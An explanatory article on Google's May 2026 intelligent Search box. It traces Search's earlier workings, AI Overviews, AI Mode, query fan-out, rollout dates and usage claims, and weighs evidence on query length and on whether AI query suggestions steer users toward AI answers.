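# Google's intelligent Search box of May 2026: longer questions, attachments, and follow-ups in AI Mode

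## How Google Search worked before the redesign

On 19 May 2026, Google announced the intelligent Search box, a new version of the box where people type their searches. It grows to fit long questions, uses AI to suggest wording, and accepts images, files, videos and Chrome tabs as well as text. In the same announcement, *A new era for AI Search*, Google connected two AI features that had started out separate. Someone who reads an AI-written summary above the ordinary results can ask a follow-up question and continue in AI Mode, Google's conversational search page.

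### Matching keywords to an index

When somebody types a query, Google searches its index, a very large database of pages that its software has already collected and analysed, rather than the live web. Google's guide for website owners divides the work into crawling, indexing and serving. During crawling, a program named Googlebot downloads pages, which it finds by following links from pages it already has or from lists that site owners submit. During indexing, other software analyses the text, titles, images and videos on each page, groups pages with similar content, and picks one from each group to represent the rest. Many pages never reach the index. Some sites block the crawler or require a login, and Google doesn't promise to index everything it has processed. During serving, Google matches the user's query to pages in the index and puts them in order.

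That order depends on hundreds of factors, and Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* sets out the main groups. For the query "change laptop brightness", the software first works out what the words are likely to mean, correcting any misspelling and allowing for synonyms, so that a manufacturer's page headed "adjust laptop brightness" still matches. Google says its synonym system, which took more than five years to build, improves over 30% of searches. The software then scores the candidates for relevance. The most basic signal is whether a page's headings or body contain the query's words, but a page with pictures of dogs and a list of breeds should still rank above one that just repeats "dogs" hundreds of times. Google also uses anonymised data on how people have interacted with earlier results.

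Google also considers a page's quality, and one sign of that is whether prominent websites link to it. Among pages that are otherwise about equal, those that load quickly and work on a phone may rank higher. Location, settings and past searches also affect the order, which is why "football" brings up the Chicago Bears in Chicago and the Premier League in London. The weight of each signal depends on the query. Freshness, for example, matters far more for news than for a dictionary definition. Google names these signals but doesn't publish a formula, so outsiders can't recompute a ranking. Sarah T. Roberts, who directs the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry at UCLA, described the system as "by design, inscrutable to end users" in GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026).

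Long before Google added AI features, the query also determined which elements appeared on the results page. A search for "bicycle repair shops" tends to return local businesses and no pictures, while "modern bicycle" is more likely to return pictures and no local businesses. AI summaries became another element that could appear for some queries and not others.

Users had to choose good keywords. The search box had been a single line for about 25 years, and a person with a complicated need had to break it into pieces, search for each one and put the answers together. In *Generative AI in Search*, Elizabeth Reid (2024), Google's vice president for Search, gave the example of someone looking for a yoga studio in Boston that is popular with locals, near their commute and offers new members a discount. A keyword search could easily find yoga studios in Boston, but the user had to work out which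 ones met the other requirements.

### Autocomplete and Google Lens

As a person types, Autocomplete suggests ways to finish the search, based largely on what other people have searched for. In an example from Google, common endings for "best star trek" include "series" and "episodes". Predictions also depend on language and location. For "driving test", people in California and Ontario see different place names, and those in Ontario see the Canadian spelling "centre". A sudden rise in interest can change predictions too, so after a basketball team's big win, predictions about that game may appear above the usual ones. According to Google's help page, the user's own past searches also influence predictions. Google suppresses some predictions, such as disparaging terms attached to a named person, but anyone can still type those words in full and get results.

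Long questions are harder for autocomplete to predict because few people have ever typed any particular twenty-word question, so there is little history to draw on. Google worked around this by predicting only the next few words. Hardly anyone searches for "the name of the thing at the front" of some object, but many people search for "the front of a ship" or "the front of a car", so autocomplete can suggest those last few words. This saves typing for someone who already knows what to ask, but does little for someone who is unsure how to phrase the question or which details would matter to the answer.

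Google Lens let people search with a camera or a picture when they couldn't name what they were looking at. *AI in Search* (Reid, 2025) reported that more than 1.5 billion people were using it each month by May 2025. Google later counted over 25 billion Lens queries a month, up from 20 billion in October 2024. Google was also preparing to let people search with video. In 2024 Reid described filming a second-hand record player with a drifting needle and getting written steps for fixing it, a feature then planned only for testers.

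### AI Overviews and AI Mode

An AI Overview is a short summary at the top of the results page, written by one of Google's Gemini language models, with links to web pages that support it. The feature began in May 2023 as part of the Search Generative Experience, an experiment that people had to join through Search Labs, Google's programme for testing unfinished features. In March 2024, according to Search Engine Land, Google started testing it on some users outside the programme. On 14 May 2024, Google began releasing it to everyone in the United States. By March 2025, the company was reporting more than a billion users of AI Overviews.

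Those users had no button to request an AI Overview. One appeared when Google's systems rated it as likely to add something to the ordinary results and had high confidence in its quality. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the company tried to keep the summaries away from highly sensitive or dangerous topics, unusual queries with little good information on the web, and sometimes breaking news. Many searches therefore showed no summary.

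Google introduced AI Mode in response to heavy users who wanted AI answers more often. It is a separate search page where a Gemini model writes the whole response and takes follow-up questions. Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* announced it on 5 March 2025 as a Search Labs experiment, at first for subscribers to the paid Google One AI Premium plan. On 20 May 2025 Google began rolling it out to all US users, with no Labs sign-up. India and the United Kingdom followed over the summer. In August, *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally* (Stein, 2025) announced its expansion to more than 180 more countries and territories, in English only and excluding the European Union. On 7 October 2025, *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations* (Budaraju, 2025) announced the addition of over 35 languages and more than 40 countries and territories,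 many of them in Europe, which brought the total to over 200 countries and territories.

By late 2025, a large part of the world had both AI Overviews and AI Mode. An AI Overview summarized a topic on the same results page as the ranked links, while AI Mode gave a fuller answer on its own page. AI Mode also tried to answer far more queries, though it too showed a list of web links instead when Google's systems had low confidence in the response.

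The larger difference between AI Overviews and AI Mode was the ability to ask follow-up questions. AI Overviews gave short answers "with no follow-up", as The Decoder's *Google is making AI Mode in Search more agentic* put it in August 2025. AI Mode kept a search bar at the bottom of the page for the next question and used the earlier questions and answers as context for interpreting it. In Google's example, a user asks for a comparison of cats and dogs and then types "Which one lives longer?" AI Mode would answer about cats and dogs even though the second question doesn't mention them. Budaraju also reported that questions in AI Mode were nearly three times as long as traditional searches.

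### Answering from retrieved pages

A language model makes a poor search engine by itself. It generates text from patterns in training data that ends at some date, and it can produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. To reduce both problems, Google has the model write from pages that Search has just fetched, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding.

According to Google's 2026 guide to the AI features, the core ranking systems use the user's question to retrieve relevant and current pages from the index. The AI system then uses specific information from those pages to generate the response, and shows links to pages that support it. AI Mode can also use Google's shopping data and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things.

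The AI answers therefore still depend on Google's older systems for crawling and ranking pages. A page can appear as a supporting link only if it is in the index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract under a link. Even when the system retrieves the right pages, its answer can be wrong. Google acknowledged in 2025 that AI Mode might misinterpret web content or miss its context, and that in rare cases it might confidently state something inaccurate.

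### Query fan-out

A single search works well when a web page answers the question as asked, but long questions often have no such page. Query fan-out splits one question into several searches, runs them at the same time and combines the results.

In an example from Google's guide, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might run separate searches on the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing weeds. Fan-out therefore divides the question and also adds to it, here by covering a choice the user didn't mention but will probably face, which is whether to use chemicals.

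A comparison puts more strain on the method. When Google launched AI Mode, one of its sample questions asked how sleep tracking differs between a smart ring, a smartwatch and a tracking mat. The company didn't publish the searches behind its answer, but a plausible split would be:

1. smart ring sleep tracking features
2. smartwatch sleep tracking features
3. sleep tracking mat features
4. how accurate are wearable sleep trackers
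5. smart ring vs smartwatch vs sleep mat

Each of these goes to Search as a separate query and returns its own set of pages. The first three gather facts about one device apiece. The fourth covers something the user would likely want to know but didn't ask, and the fifth checks whether anyone has already compared the devices. The model can also search in more than one round. Google described it as making a plan, conducting searches and adjusting the plan according to what it finds, so if the search about the mat found little of use, another could follow. The model then writes one answer, perhaps device by device, with links to pages from different searches.

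Before, the person would have done all this manually, using five queries and several open tabs. The automatic version is quicker, but the user no longer makes some of the decisions, including which sub-questions to ask. It also affects websites, because a page can support an answer after matching a query that no human typed.

Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode* reported that Google also used the technique for some AI Overviews and for Deep Search, a research feature that could issue hundreds of searches for a single report. AI Mode and AI Overviews could use different models and techniques, and Google's *AI features and your website* told site owners that the responses and links would vary between them.

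### Two features in two places

Users had to decide how to search without knowing whether an ordinary search would produce an AI Overview. Google's researchers noticed this problem early. *A closer look inside AI Mode* (Marini, 2025), an account of how the company built the feature, quotes research director Claudia Smith on users who liked AI Overviews but "didn't know when they'd appear". Some of these users were trying to trigger them.

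AI Mode gave those people a dependable place to go if they knew it existed and could find its tab, web address or icon in the Google app. Google had made it look separate on purpose. Smith explained that the team designed the interface to signal something new, after Google had spent 25 years teaching people to search with minimal input. This was a reasonable way to introduce an experiment to enthusiasts, but it was awkward for everyone else, who now needed to know the difference between two AI products to look something up. They might also read an AI Overview, think of a second question and find nowhere on the page to ask it.

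In December 2025, Google tested a link from AI Overviews to AI Mode on phones. Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Search, explained the aim in a post that Thurrott quoted: "You shouldn't have to think about where or how to ask your question." The link reached mobile users worldwide in January 2026, but it helped only those who had already received an AI Overview. Someone starting a new search with a long question still had to choose between the ordinary results and AI Mode, and know where to find AI Mode.

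## What Google announced and what reached users

At I/O, its annual developer conference, Google announced the intelligent Search box, a way to move from AI Overviews to AI Mode, and a new default model for AI Mode. Each had its own release terms, so a user could get one on 19 May and wait months for another.

### Release terms

9to5Google's *Google gets ‘intelligent’ Search box redesign, information agents, mini apps, & more* (2026) listed three shortcuts under the box's text field: AI Mode, Talk and Create. Talk opens Search Live, a spoken version of Search, and Create opens Google's image generator, Nano Banana. The plus menu let people add a document, or a picture from their gallery or camera. Search Engine Roundtable, a news site about search engines, also mentioned Chrome tabs as something people could add. The two descriptions probably come from different devices, since gallery and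 camera options are typical of phones.

Google began releasing the box on 19 May in all the countries and languages where AI Mode was available. It said the box was "starting to roll out" and gave no date by which everyone would have it. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), a list of highlights from the conference, described the box as "launching", so anyone who read only that list could easily have thought it was already available everywhere.

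Google announced the path from AI Overviews to AI Mode without a staged rollout, describing it as "live today across desktop and mobile, worldwide". Robby Stein used almost the same words in an X post reproduced by the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026). Phone users had had a version of it since January.

On the same day, Google announced three other changes that are not part of the Search box: information agents that monitor the web in the background, interfaces that Search generates for a particular question, and wider access to Personal Intelligence, which can draw on a user's Gmail and photos.

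### A new default model

On 19 May, the new Gemini 3.5 Flash became the default model for all AI Mode users worldwide. It wrote the answer unless the user picked another model.

Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper Gemini models. Google reported that 3.5 Flash beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, from its more powerful line, on difficult tests of coding and agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to complete a task in many steps. The Flash model scored 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, and 83.6% on MCP Atlas, which tests the use of outside tools. Neither test measures whether a search answer matches the pages it cites.

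As evidence of speed, Google cited a chart by the research firm Artificial Analysis that shows 3.5 Flash as both capable and fast. Google also said the model could help with long tasks, such as preparing financial documents, often at less than half the cost of other leading models. The lower cost probably mattered to Google because it offers AI Mode free to a billion people. But Google did not give a response time for AI Mode, which depends on how long its searches take as well as on the model's speed.

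By mid-November, Google had added a newer generation of models to AI Mode. Barry Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* that Gemini 4 Hydrogen was available there to all users. Gemini 4 Carbon had started with subscribers to the Ultra plan and reached the Pro plan less than a week later. Google had also removed the model's name from the top of the AI Mode page, so people who had chosen a particular model could no longer see their choice there. Rajan Patel, Google's vice president of engineering for Search, confirmed that the removal was deliberate and said the company was working out how to bring back an indicator.

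### How new the box was

Google called the new version its biggest upgrade to the Search box in over 25 years, but didn't explain how it compared upgrades. Users already had several of the new version's features.

The clearest precedent is the plus menu of December 2025. Google replaced the magnifying glass at the left of the google.com search bar with a plus icon, which offered "Upload image" and "Upload file". According to Li's *The Google Search homepage adds a ‘plus’ menu*, both abilities already existed, but the menu made them easier to notice. It worked only in desktop browsers and didn't require people to sign in. By 16 December it had rolled out in the United States, and Google was extending it in English to other countries with AI Mode.

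Five months before I/O, English-speaking desktop users could already attach a picture or file to a search from the homepage, and people with the Google app could do the same after tapping the search bar. Google had also spent the previous year testing versions of the new box on some users, including one with the expanding field, which Search Engine Roundtable noticed at the time.

Compared with the plus menu, the May release added AI query suggestions and an expanding text field, brought videos and Chrome tabs into the same box, and was available in every language AI Mode supported. It changed very little for someone typing a short query, but much more for someone asking a long question in a language other than English with a document attached.

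Google's claim is easiest to defend if it refers only to the search box. AI Overviews and AI Mode were bigger changes to Search, but they happened on the pages people reached after typing. Autocomplete also arrived within those 25 years and also changed what people see as they type, and Google gave no reason for ranking it below the new box.

### France

Google tied the box to AI Mode, so countries without AI Mode had to wait. The release that Google described as "worldwide" therefore left out France, one of the largest countries in Europe. France also had no AI Overviews for users to follow up on, although Google had brought them to nine other European countries, including Germany and Spain, in March 2025.

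Google didn't mention this exception in its announcement. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, pieced it together from Google's help forum. On 21 May, a user travelling in France asked why AI Overviews had disappeared. Two of the forum's recognised product experts replied the next day that the feature was unavailable there, and one attributed this to regional restrictions. Availability depended on the user's physical location rather than their account's home country, so the same person could see AI Overviews in Madrid but not in Paris. Another 68 people marked that they had the same question.

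Google launched both features in France on 22 July. Pascal de Sortiraparis and My de Sortiraparis (2026), in *Google Overview lands in France*, told readers to expect a gradual release over several days. The new features they listed included dropping a photo or file directly into the search field and an automatic switch to AI Mode when a user asks a follow-up. French users were getting AI Overviews, AI Mode and the connection between them at the same time, while people in the United States had received them in stages over more than two years.

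Google published no detailed reason for the delay. Sébastien Missoffe, the managing director of Google France, said there had been "regulatory blocks" that the company believed were now gone. Pascal and My de Sortiraparis attributed the delay to a long dispute over neighbouring rights, which entitle press publishers to payment when online platforms reuse their work. In March 2024 the French competition authority fined Google €250 million for failing to keep its commitments to publishers in that dispute. Google did not consult publishers before the launch, according to Journal du Net's *Google lance AI Overviews en France sans concertation* (2026).

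### The desktop homepage

Google named the countries and languages for the Search box's release but gave no separate dates for the desktop homepage, mobile browsers, the Google app or Chrome. Journalists and search consultants posted screenshots showing some of the places where the box had appeared, mostly on desktop.

On 10 August, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Home Page Create Images, Ask About Files & Brainstorm Buttons* (2026) showed a homepage with three new buttons below the box. They replaced the "Google Search" and "I'm Feeling Lucky" buttons, two of the oldest features on the page. Google had not shown the new buttons in its May demonstration. Stein called the change "a small test on desktop" and said the box worked as before. People could still type a question and press Enter, which Stein said was how most people searched.

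Three months later, on 20 November, *Google's homepage is losing its iconic 'Google Search' button* (Mehta, 2026) reported that Google was rolling out a similar design worldwide, phasing out the button but keeping "I'm Feeling Lucky". Creating images, uploading files and brainstorming with Gemini, previously options in the plus menu, now had their own buttons. Pressing Enter still brought up ordinary results.

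Google's confirmation, a 19 November post by Stein quoted in *Google Officially Rolls Out Collapsible Sidebar On Search* (Schwartz, 2026), covered only a new sidebar that lists a user's recent AI searches so that they can return to them. The sidebar was released worldwide on desktop, and Stein said it had "made a big difference" in testing, without giving numbers. Some users had it before the post, including Schwartz, who had been using it for about three weeks. The claim that the buttons were released worldwide comes only from Mehta's report.

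On 25 November Google changed the homepage again, turning the AI Mode button into a switch. Each click moved the page from ordinary Search to AI Mode or back. *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (Schwartz, 2026) demonstrates this with a recording.

Some users instead saw fewer AI features that month. The search consultant Glenn Gabe got a results page with no AI Mode tab and an AI Overview with no "Ask anything" field for follow-ups. *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* (Schwartz, 2026) reported this on 13 November. Schwartz couldn't reproduce it but had a screenshot from ten days earlier of a homepage without the AI Mode button. Google has long hidden features from some users as a test, and this may have been another case.

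### Phones and Chrome

The Google app got a redesigned search bar in October. *Google is rolling out a redesigned search bar in the Google app* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) described a slimmer white bar with a plus icon on its left for attaching images and files, creating pictures or changing AI Mode's model. Previously, the plus icon appeared only after the user tapped the bar. The redesign removed that step, so people who might never have found the option could see it.

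Below the bar, two buttons that had shown only icons now had the labels "Create" and "Talk". 9to5Google had listed shortcuts with those names in May, so part of the design Google presented at I/O seems to have taken almost five months to reach the front page of its app.

Reports differed on how widely the new bar had been released. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing New Search Bar In Google App*, called it a test and didn't have it, but noticed that the text inside now read "Ask Google" instead of "Search". Gangwar and AssembleDebug had checked several phones with the latest version of the app and found the new bar on all of them. Their evidence is stronger and suggests a wide release that hadn't yet reached everyone.

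Availability in mobile browsers is harder to trace. The December 2025 plus menu wasn't available there, and the May release terms made no distinction between mobile browsers and the app.

The redesign uses Chrome mainly by letting people add open tabs to a question. 9to5Google's *Google brings full AI Mode prompt box to Chrome address bar* covered a separate field for AI Mode in the desktop browser's address bar. A person who types there has already chosen AI Mode, while the intelligent Search box leads to the ordinary results page.

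### Google's usage figures

Around the time of the announcement, Google said that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users a year after its debut and that its queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Google also said that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion users and that total searches had reached a record in the previous quarter.

If queries double every quarter, they grow eightfold in three quarters, and Google said the growth was faster than that. But Google didn't publish the starting number, so AI Mode's share of searches could still be small or could now be large. If AI Mode began with 0.1% of all Google searches and the total stayed the same, an eightfold rise would bring it to 0.8%. If it began with 2%, the same rise would bring it to 16%, or nearly one search in six.

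The user counts are also hard to interpret because Google didn't define a user in the announcement. A monthly count normally includes anyone who used a product at least once that month, so one accidental tap on AI Mode could count as much as thirty days of heavy use. PPC Land reported that AI Mode had more than 75 million daily users in February 2026, less than a tenth of the monthly figure from May. The true ratio of daily to monthly users was probably higher, because AI Mode was growing fast between those months.

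AI Overviews appear without anyone asking for them, so their 2.5 billion users may include many people who scrolled past them. The AI Mode count is also harder to interpret now that tapping "Show more" under an AI Overview can take someone into AI Mode unintentionally. Google didn't say whether it counts these people.

A record number of searches is normal for a service that is still growing. More searches could mean people are asking about more things, or that they need more attempts to get what they want. If Google counts each follow-up as a query, a conversation with four follow-ups adds five to the total. Schwartz disliked the new sidebar but thought it might well increase the number of queries.

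Google measured all of this before the box came out, so none of it can show the box's effect. The next figures came with the results for July to September, when Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, said that AI investments were driving searches and that the annual growth rate was the highest in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The box was reaching more users during those months, but France also got AI Overviews and AI Mode, and a companywide total can't separate one cause from another. Comparing people who had the box with similar people who didn't would be much more informative.

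*Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* (Kanchwala) reports that Pichai also said AI Mode queries were about three times as long as traditional searches. Google had given nearly the same ratio in October 2025, seven months before the redesign, so the figure doesn't show that the larger box has led people to write longer questions. It doesn't rule that out either, because the box also handles ordinary searches, and if those grew longer too, the ratio could stay the same or even fall.

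## Long questions and the AI suggestions that help write them

Google overhauled the Search box to handle the longer, more complicated questions people ask chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Google Revamps Search for AI Era, Debuts Coding Tools* (2026). The new box has more room for these questions and offers AI query suggestions to help people write them.

### The expanding field

An empty intelligent Search box looks much like the old single-line one, as GBH noted, and it grows as the user types.

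In a single-line box, the opening words of a long question slide out of view. Someone who has typed thirty words about a holiday can't see whether they have already given the dates, and has to move the cursor back to fix a mistake near the start. Many people would rather shorten the question. An expanding field keeps more of the question visible, so they can reread and edit it before searching.

The size of a field also suggests how much to write. On a paper form, people will probably write a few words if "reason for visit" has one line, and a paragraph if it has half a blank page. Google's box gives only a weak hint because it starts small, and someone who types three words and presses Enter never sees it grow. It probably most helps people who have started a long question and would otherwise have shortened it.

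### Keyword and conversational queries

A keyword query is a few search terms, usually without grammar. A conversational query describes the need as someone might to a librarian, often in full sentences. In her I/O keynote, excerpted in On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, Reid contrasted "nearby hikes" with a request for a full-day itinerary with good views, trails that allow dogs and a lunch spot with parking.

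Someone looking for a hotel might type the keywords "cheap hotel Lisbon metro". They might instead write a conversational query, such as "I need a hotel in Lisbon for the nights of 9 and 10 October, under €120 a night and a short walk from the metro. I'm bringing a baby, so nothing above a bar."

| Part of the need | Keyword query | Conversational query |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Lisbon, metro | Lisbon, a short walk from the metro |
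| Date | Missing | Nights of 9 and 10 October |
| Budget | "Cheap" | Under €120 a night |
| Exclusion | Missing | Nothing above a bar |

Someone who searches with keywords applies the missing details later, by entering dates on a booking site, setting a price limit and rejecting the hotel with a nightclub downstairs. With a conversational query, the software does this filtering, and the person has to trust that it applied every condition. The list of hotels could look the same even if the software had missed the nightclub.

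Exclusions are especially awkward to express as keywords. Adding "bar" to the search could bring up hotels that advertise a bar. Putting a minus sign before the word excludes pages that contain it, but that could also remove a hotel whose page includes the phrase "no bar on site".

Searches can get longer without people telling Google any more about what they need, though. For example, the full sentence "Could you tell me what the capital of Peru is?" has five times as many words as "capital Peru" but the same meaning.

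### Query length in 2025 and 2026

Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S*, published in May 2026, reports that American users' AI Mode queries were three times as long as traditional ones, the ratio Google usually gives. That has changed little since Google reported that the first testers' queries were two to three times the usual length.

This ratio compares two kinds of search, so it can't show how either has changed over time. People with a long question are more likely to choose AI Mode, so its queries would be longer than average even if nobody had changed their habits. In *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (2026), Shivani Mohan, Google's vice president for data science and user research, also reported growth in both short and long AI Mode queries. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google tells advertisers AI search queries now run 3x longer* that when Google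 gave advertisers the same ratio in the autumn, it dropped the caveat that the May data covered only AI Mode.

A few very long queries can also raise the average. If nine people type the usual four words each and the tenth person pastes in 84, the average is twelve words, three times the usual length, even though only one person's query was longer than usual. Pasting is plausible in AI Mode, where "summarize" is one of the top keywords and people ask for help editing documents and essays. Google's May report doesn't give a median, which a few very long queries would affect much less.

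Semrush, which sells search marketing software, found a smaller gap. In its study, AI Mode queries averaged 7.22 words and traditional queries averaged 4.0, a ratio of about 1.8. Google and Semrush may have studied different users, and Google doesn't say whether it measured length in words or characters.

Adido, a British marketing agency, objected that saying queries are two or three times as long means little without the original length. In the 2025 data it examined, half of all impressions, meaning appearances of a link in search results, came from queries of up to 8.64 words. Tripling that figure gives about 26 words, compared with 12 from Semrush's baseline. Adido's figure isn't an average per search, however, because searches that produce more impressions count more.

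#### Changes in ordinary searches

Following ordinary Google searches over time is a more useful way to find out whether people are changing how they search. RealityMine's *AI-powered search* (2026) did this with panels of users in the United States and the United Kingdom. Between May 2025 and spring 2026, the average US search grew from 24 characters to 26, or about 8%. RealityMine reports the same percentage for the UK, but its figures there show growth from 21 characters to 26, which is about 24%, so at least one of the UK numbers must be wrong.

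Two extra characters are less than a typical word. The change was clearer in the share of searches with more than 30 characters, which grew by 17% in the US and 24% in the UK. More searches also began with question words, and phrases such as "explain" and "compare" became more common from a low base. The mix of purposes barely changed, which suggests that people were mostly wording the same needs differently.

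Data from the research firm Datos also suggests that searches are getting longer. PPC Land (2026) reported on its analysis of tens of millions of desktop users in the last quarter of 2025. In the US, searches of six to nine words grew fastest, and searches of 15 words or more were about as common as seven-word ones, though their numbers fluctuated more. In the EU and UK, six-word searches and those of more than 15 words increased most, but very long searches were still rarer than in the US. *Signals in the Clickstream* (Sussman, 2025) found that queries within AI Mode also got longer between May and August 2025.

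All of this happened before the intelligent Search box. Google seems to have built it for a habit that was already spreading, and a rise in query length after May 2026 could partly be a continuation of the same trend.

#### Conflicting advertising data

Google's reports to advertisers on the searches that triggered their ads provide another measure of query length. In Search Engine Land's *Google Ads data shows query length shift post-AI Mode*, marketing executive Jason Tabeling reported that queries of one or two words fell from 42% of ad impressions in January 2025 to 24%, while those of three or four words rose from 33% to 48%. The article gives the end date as August 2026, but a copy saved in July 2026 already contained that date, so the figures can't serve as a before-and-after test of the new box.

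*AI search activity is nearly invisible in Google Ads search terms reports* (Kerhoas, 2026), a much larger study covering more than 400 advertising accounts, found no clear shift toward longer reported queries. Its larger sample makes it better evidence about what advertisers see, but Kerhoas also found gaps in the reports. If Google leaves many AI searches out of them, people could be asking much longer questions without advertisers knowing. The queries in an account also depend on which searches the advertiser chose to target, so a change of settings can look like a change in how people search.

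RealityMine and Datos recorded searches whether or not an ad appeared, so their data are better suited to this question. Together, they suggest that ordinary searches have gradually become longer, but by much less than the threefold gap Google reports for AI Mode.

### How AI query suggestions work

AI query suggestions are AI-generated proposals for wording or extending a question as someone types it. Reid said in the keynote that they offer "nuances that you might not have even thought to add". Nick Fox, who oversees Search and Maps at Google, said the aim is to help people "formulate your whole question" (quoted in PPC Land, 2026).

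When someone types "hotel in Lisbon", autocomplete might predict "with pool" because many people have searched for that. An AI suggestion might instead add "for two nights in October with a baby, near the metro", even if nobody has ever typed that phrase. Autocomplete lacks search history for long questions. Writing new text would get around this problem, and is probably what Google means by suggestions that "go beyond autocomplete".

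Spelling correction is more limited than the Search box's AI suggestions because it turns "Lisbn" into "Lisbon" without adding anything to the request. AI Mode also suggests follow-up questions, but only after it has answered. When the On Point host Meghna Chakrabarti tried it on air, it ended its response by suggesting more questions about the same topic. Users can judge those suggestions against the answer, whereas suggestions in the Search box appear earlier, when users may not yet know which details matter.

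Google has disclosed little about how it produces the suggestions. Its announcement describes them as AI-powered and designed to anticipate what the user wants, but doesn't name the model that writes them, which may or may not be Gemini 3.5 Flash, AI Mode's default. The announcement also doesn't explain whether the system uses a person's past searches, how it chooses between possible suggestions, or whether it applies the rules that suppress some autocomplete predictions. A Google patent for a similar method wouldn't show how Google produces these suggestions, because companies patent many ideas they never use in a product.

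### Whether suggestions steer people toward AI answers

Journalist Lance Ulanoff asked Google whether people who don't want AI could opt out. In an emailed reply, quoted in TechRadar's *This new search box does not mean that you'll only get AI* (2026), Google said the updated suggestion system helps people form long questions, "where an AI response is likely the most helpful". It added that people would continue to get a range of results. Ulanoff noted that people could not opt out of the box itself.

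Google's explanation also supports an argument that the suggestions steer people. Suppose someone types "back pain" and accepts a suggestion that turns it into "what exercises help lower back pain after sitting all day". They have accepted some extra words, but they haven't said they would rather read an AI summary than a physiotherapist's website. Yet if Google tends to show AI answers where it expects them to help, the longer question makes a summary more likely.

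This could happen even if Google's designers only wanted to save people effort, because a system that rewards suggestions for producing satisfying AI answers might learn to propose questions that suit AI. Google has a commercial interest in longer questions, since they help it choose ads, but that doesn't show it designed the suggestions for that purpose.

Data from RealityMine offers some indirect support for the idea that Google shapes how people ask. Kate Jacobs, an analyst there, found searches changing in similar ways among heavy ChatGPT users, light users and non-users. Jacobs concluded that Google had changed what works, because conversational queries now bring up more AI Overviews and people adapt to that. But people who don't use ChatGPT may have picked up the habit of asking conversationally from another chatbot or from AI Mode. The data also predates the new box, so it can't be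 used to measure the effect of the box's suggestions.

The main reply is that a fuller question gets a better result. With "cheap hotel Lisbon metro", Google has to guess the dates and the price limit, and it can't know about the baby. The longer version supplies all three details, and query fan-out could run separate searches for some of them. Even Ulanoff, who worried about where the redesign was leading, thought guidance in the box might make AI Overviews richer and more accurate.

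That reply and the steering argument can both be right, since a long question may produce a better answer and also move the user toward AI. They conflict over whether the user needed the AI answer to get the benefit. Comparing a long question answered by AI with a short query answered by links can't settle this, because both the question and the type of answer differ. If the same long question led people to equally good conclusions through ordinary links, the benefit would come from the extra detail in the question.

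Search logs would need to record which words the user typed and which they accepted from a suggestion. Otherwise, an eighteen-word query might be entirely the user's own or three words from the user and fifteen from a suggestion. Researchers could also ask people to write down what they need before searching, then randomly give some of them AI suggestions, some autocomplete and some no suggestions. They could compare each final query with the person's notes to see how often a suggestion recovered a forgotten detail and how often it introduced a new one. Within each group, half could get an AI answer and half only links, and researchers could then test everyone on what they had concluded. Google may already have some of this evidence from testing the box before release.

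### When a longer question is no better

Some searches need only one word. A person who types "YouTube" probably wants the site, and any suggestion that turns this into a question is a distraction. Suggestions are more useful for an ambiguous word such as "mercury", where a few more words would show whether the person means the planet or the metal. In either case, people can ignore the suggestions and press Enter.

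A question with a false premise is harder to improve. Someone might ask, "Why did Einstein fail maths at school?", when in fact he didn't. A helpful suggestion would be "Did Einstein fail maths at school?", which asks whether the claim is true. But a system designed only to make the question more complete might suggest "Why did Einstein fail maths at school, and how did he overcome it?", which is longer and more specific but adds a second question based on the same mistake. The keywords "Einstein maths school" would have left out the false claim. Google hasn't said in its descriptions of the feature how the suggestions handle such questions.

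Wording can also bias the answer to a question of opinion. Chakrabarti asked AI Mode whether the Supreme Court's rulings on the Voting Rights Act were good or bad for American democracy, and it listed arguments for each view. If a suggestion had completed the question as "why are the rulings bad for democracy", the answer might have given only one side. A user who accepted that suggestion for convenience could conclude that the evidence was one-sided.

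A suggestion can also add a condition that the user never had. Reid presented unexpected nuances as a benefit, and they often will be, since someone planning a hike may have forgotten about parking. But if someone without a dog accepts "dog-friendly trails with great views" because they want the views, Search may leave out every trail that bans dogs. Unlike query fan-out, which can add topics to a search while keeping the original request, an accepted suggestion changes the request. The condition may also carry over to follow-up questions. The user can delete it, but they have little reason to suspect that anything is missing when they see a list of pleasant trails.

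## Images, files, videos and browser tabs as part of a question

The intelligent Search box accepts multimodal queries, which combine text with an image, a file, a video or a Chrome tab. This helps when a question is hard to type, such as when someone has a broken plastic part and doesn't know its name, or wants to ask about a page of a manual without retyping it. Google had been adding these abilities to AI Mode gradually since 2025, and each still has its own rules.

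### Adding images and files

AI Mode accepted images before it accepted files, videos or browser tabs. Google's *Bringing multimodal search to AI Mode* announced in 2025 that American testers could take or upload a picture and ask about it in the Google app for Android and iPhone. THE Journal's *Google Releases Learning-Themed AI Mode Features for Search* (2025) reported on 30 July that image and PDF uploads were launching on desktop computers in the United States. But Google's own post, *New ways to learn and explore with AI Mode in Search*, said images would arrive that week and PDFs in the coming weeks, so most people probably got PDFs in August. Google offered PDF uploads to adults using English in the United States and India.

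In AI Mode on a computer, people can choose a file, drag it onto the page or paste it, according to Google's help page. On a phone they use the plus menu, so an Android user reading a document in another app has to open AI Mode and find the document again. *Google's testing a faster way to share your files with AI Mode* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) described unfinished code for a shortcut that would send a document to AI Mode from Android's sharing menu.

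AI Mode now accepts up to ten images with one question (Schwartz, *Google AI Mode Supports Multiple Image Uploads*, 27 November 2026). A user can photograph every page of a letter, or a dented car door from several angles, and ask about all the pictures together.

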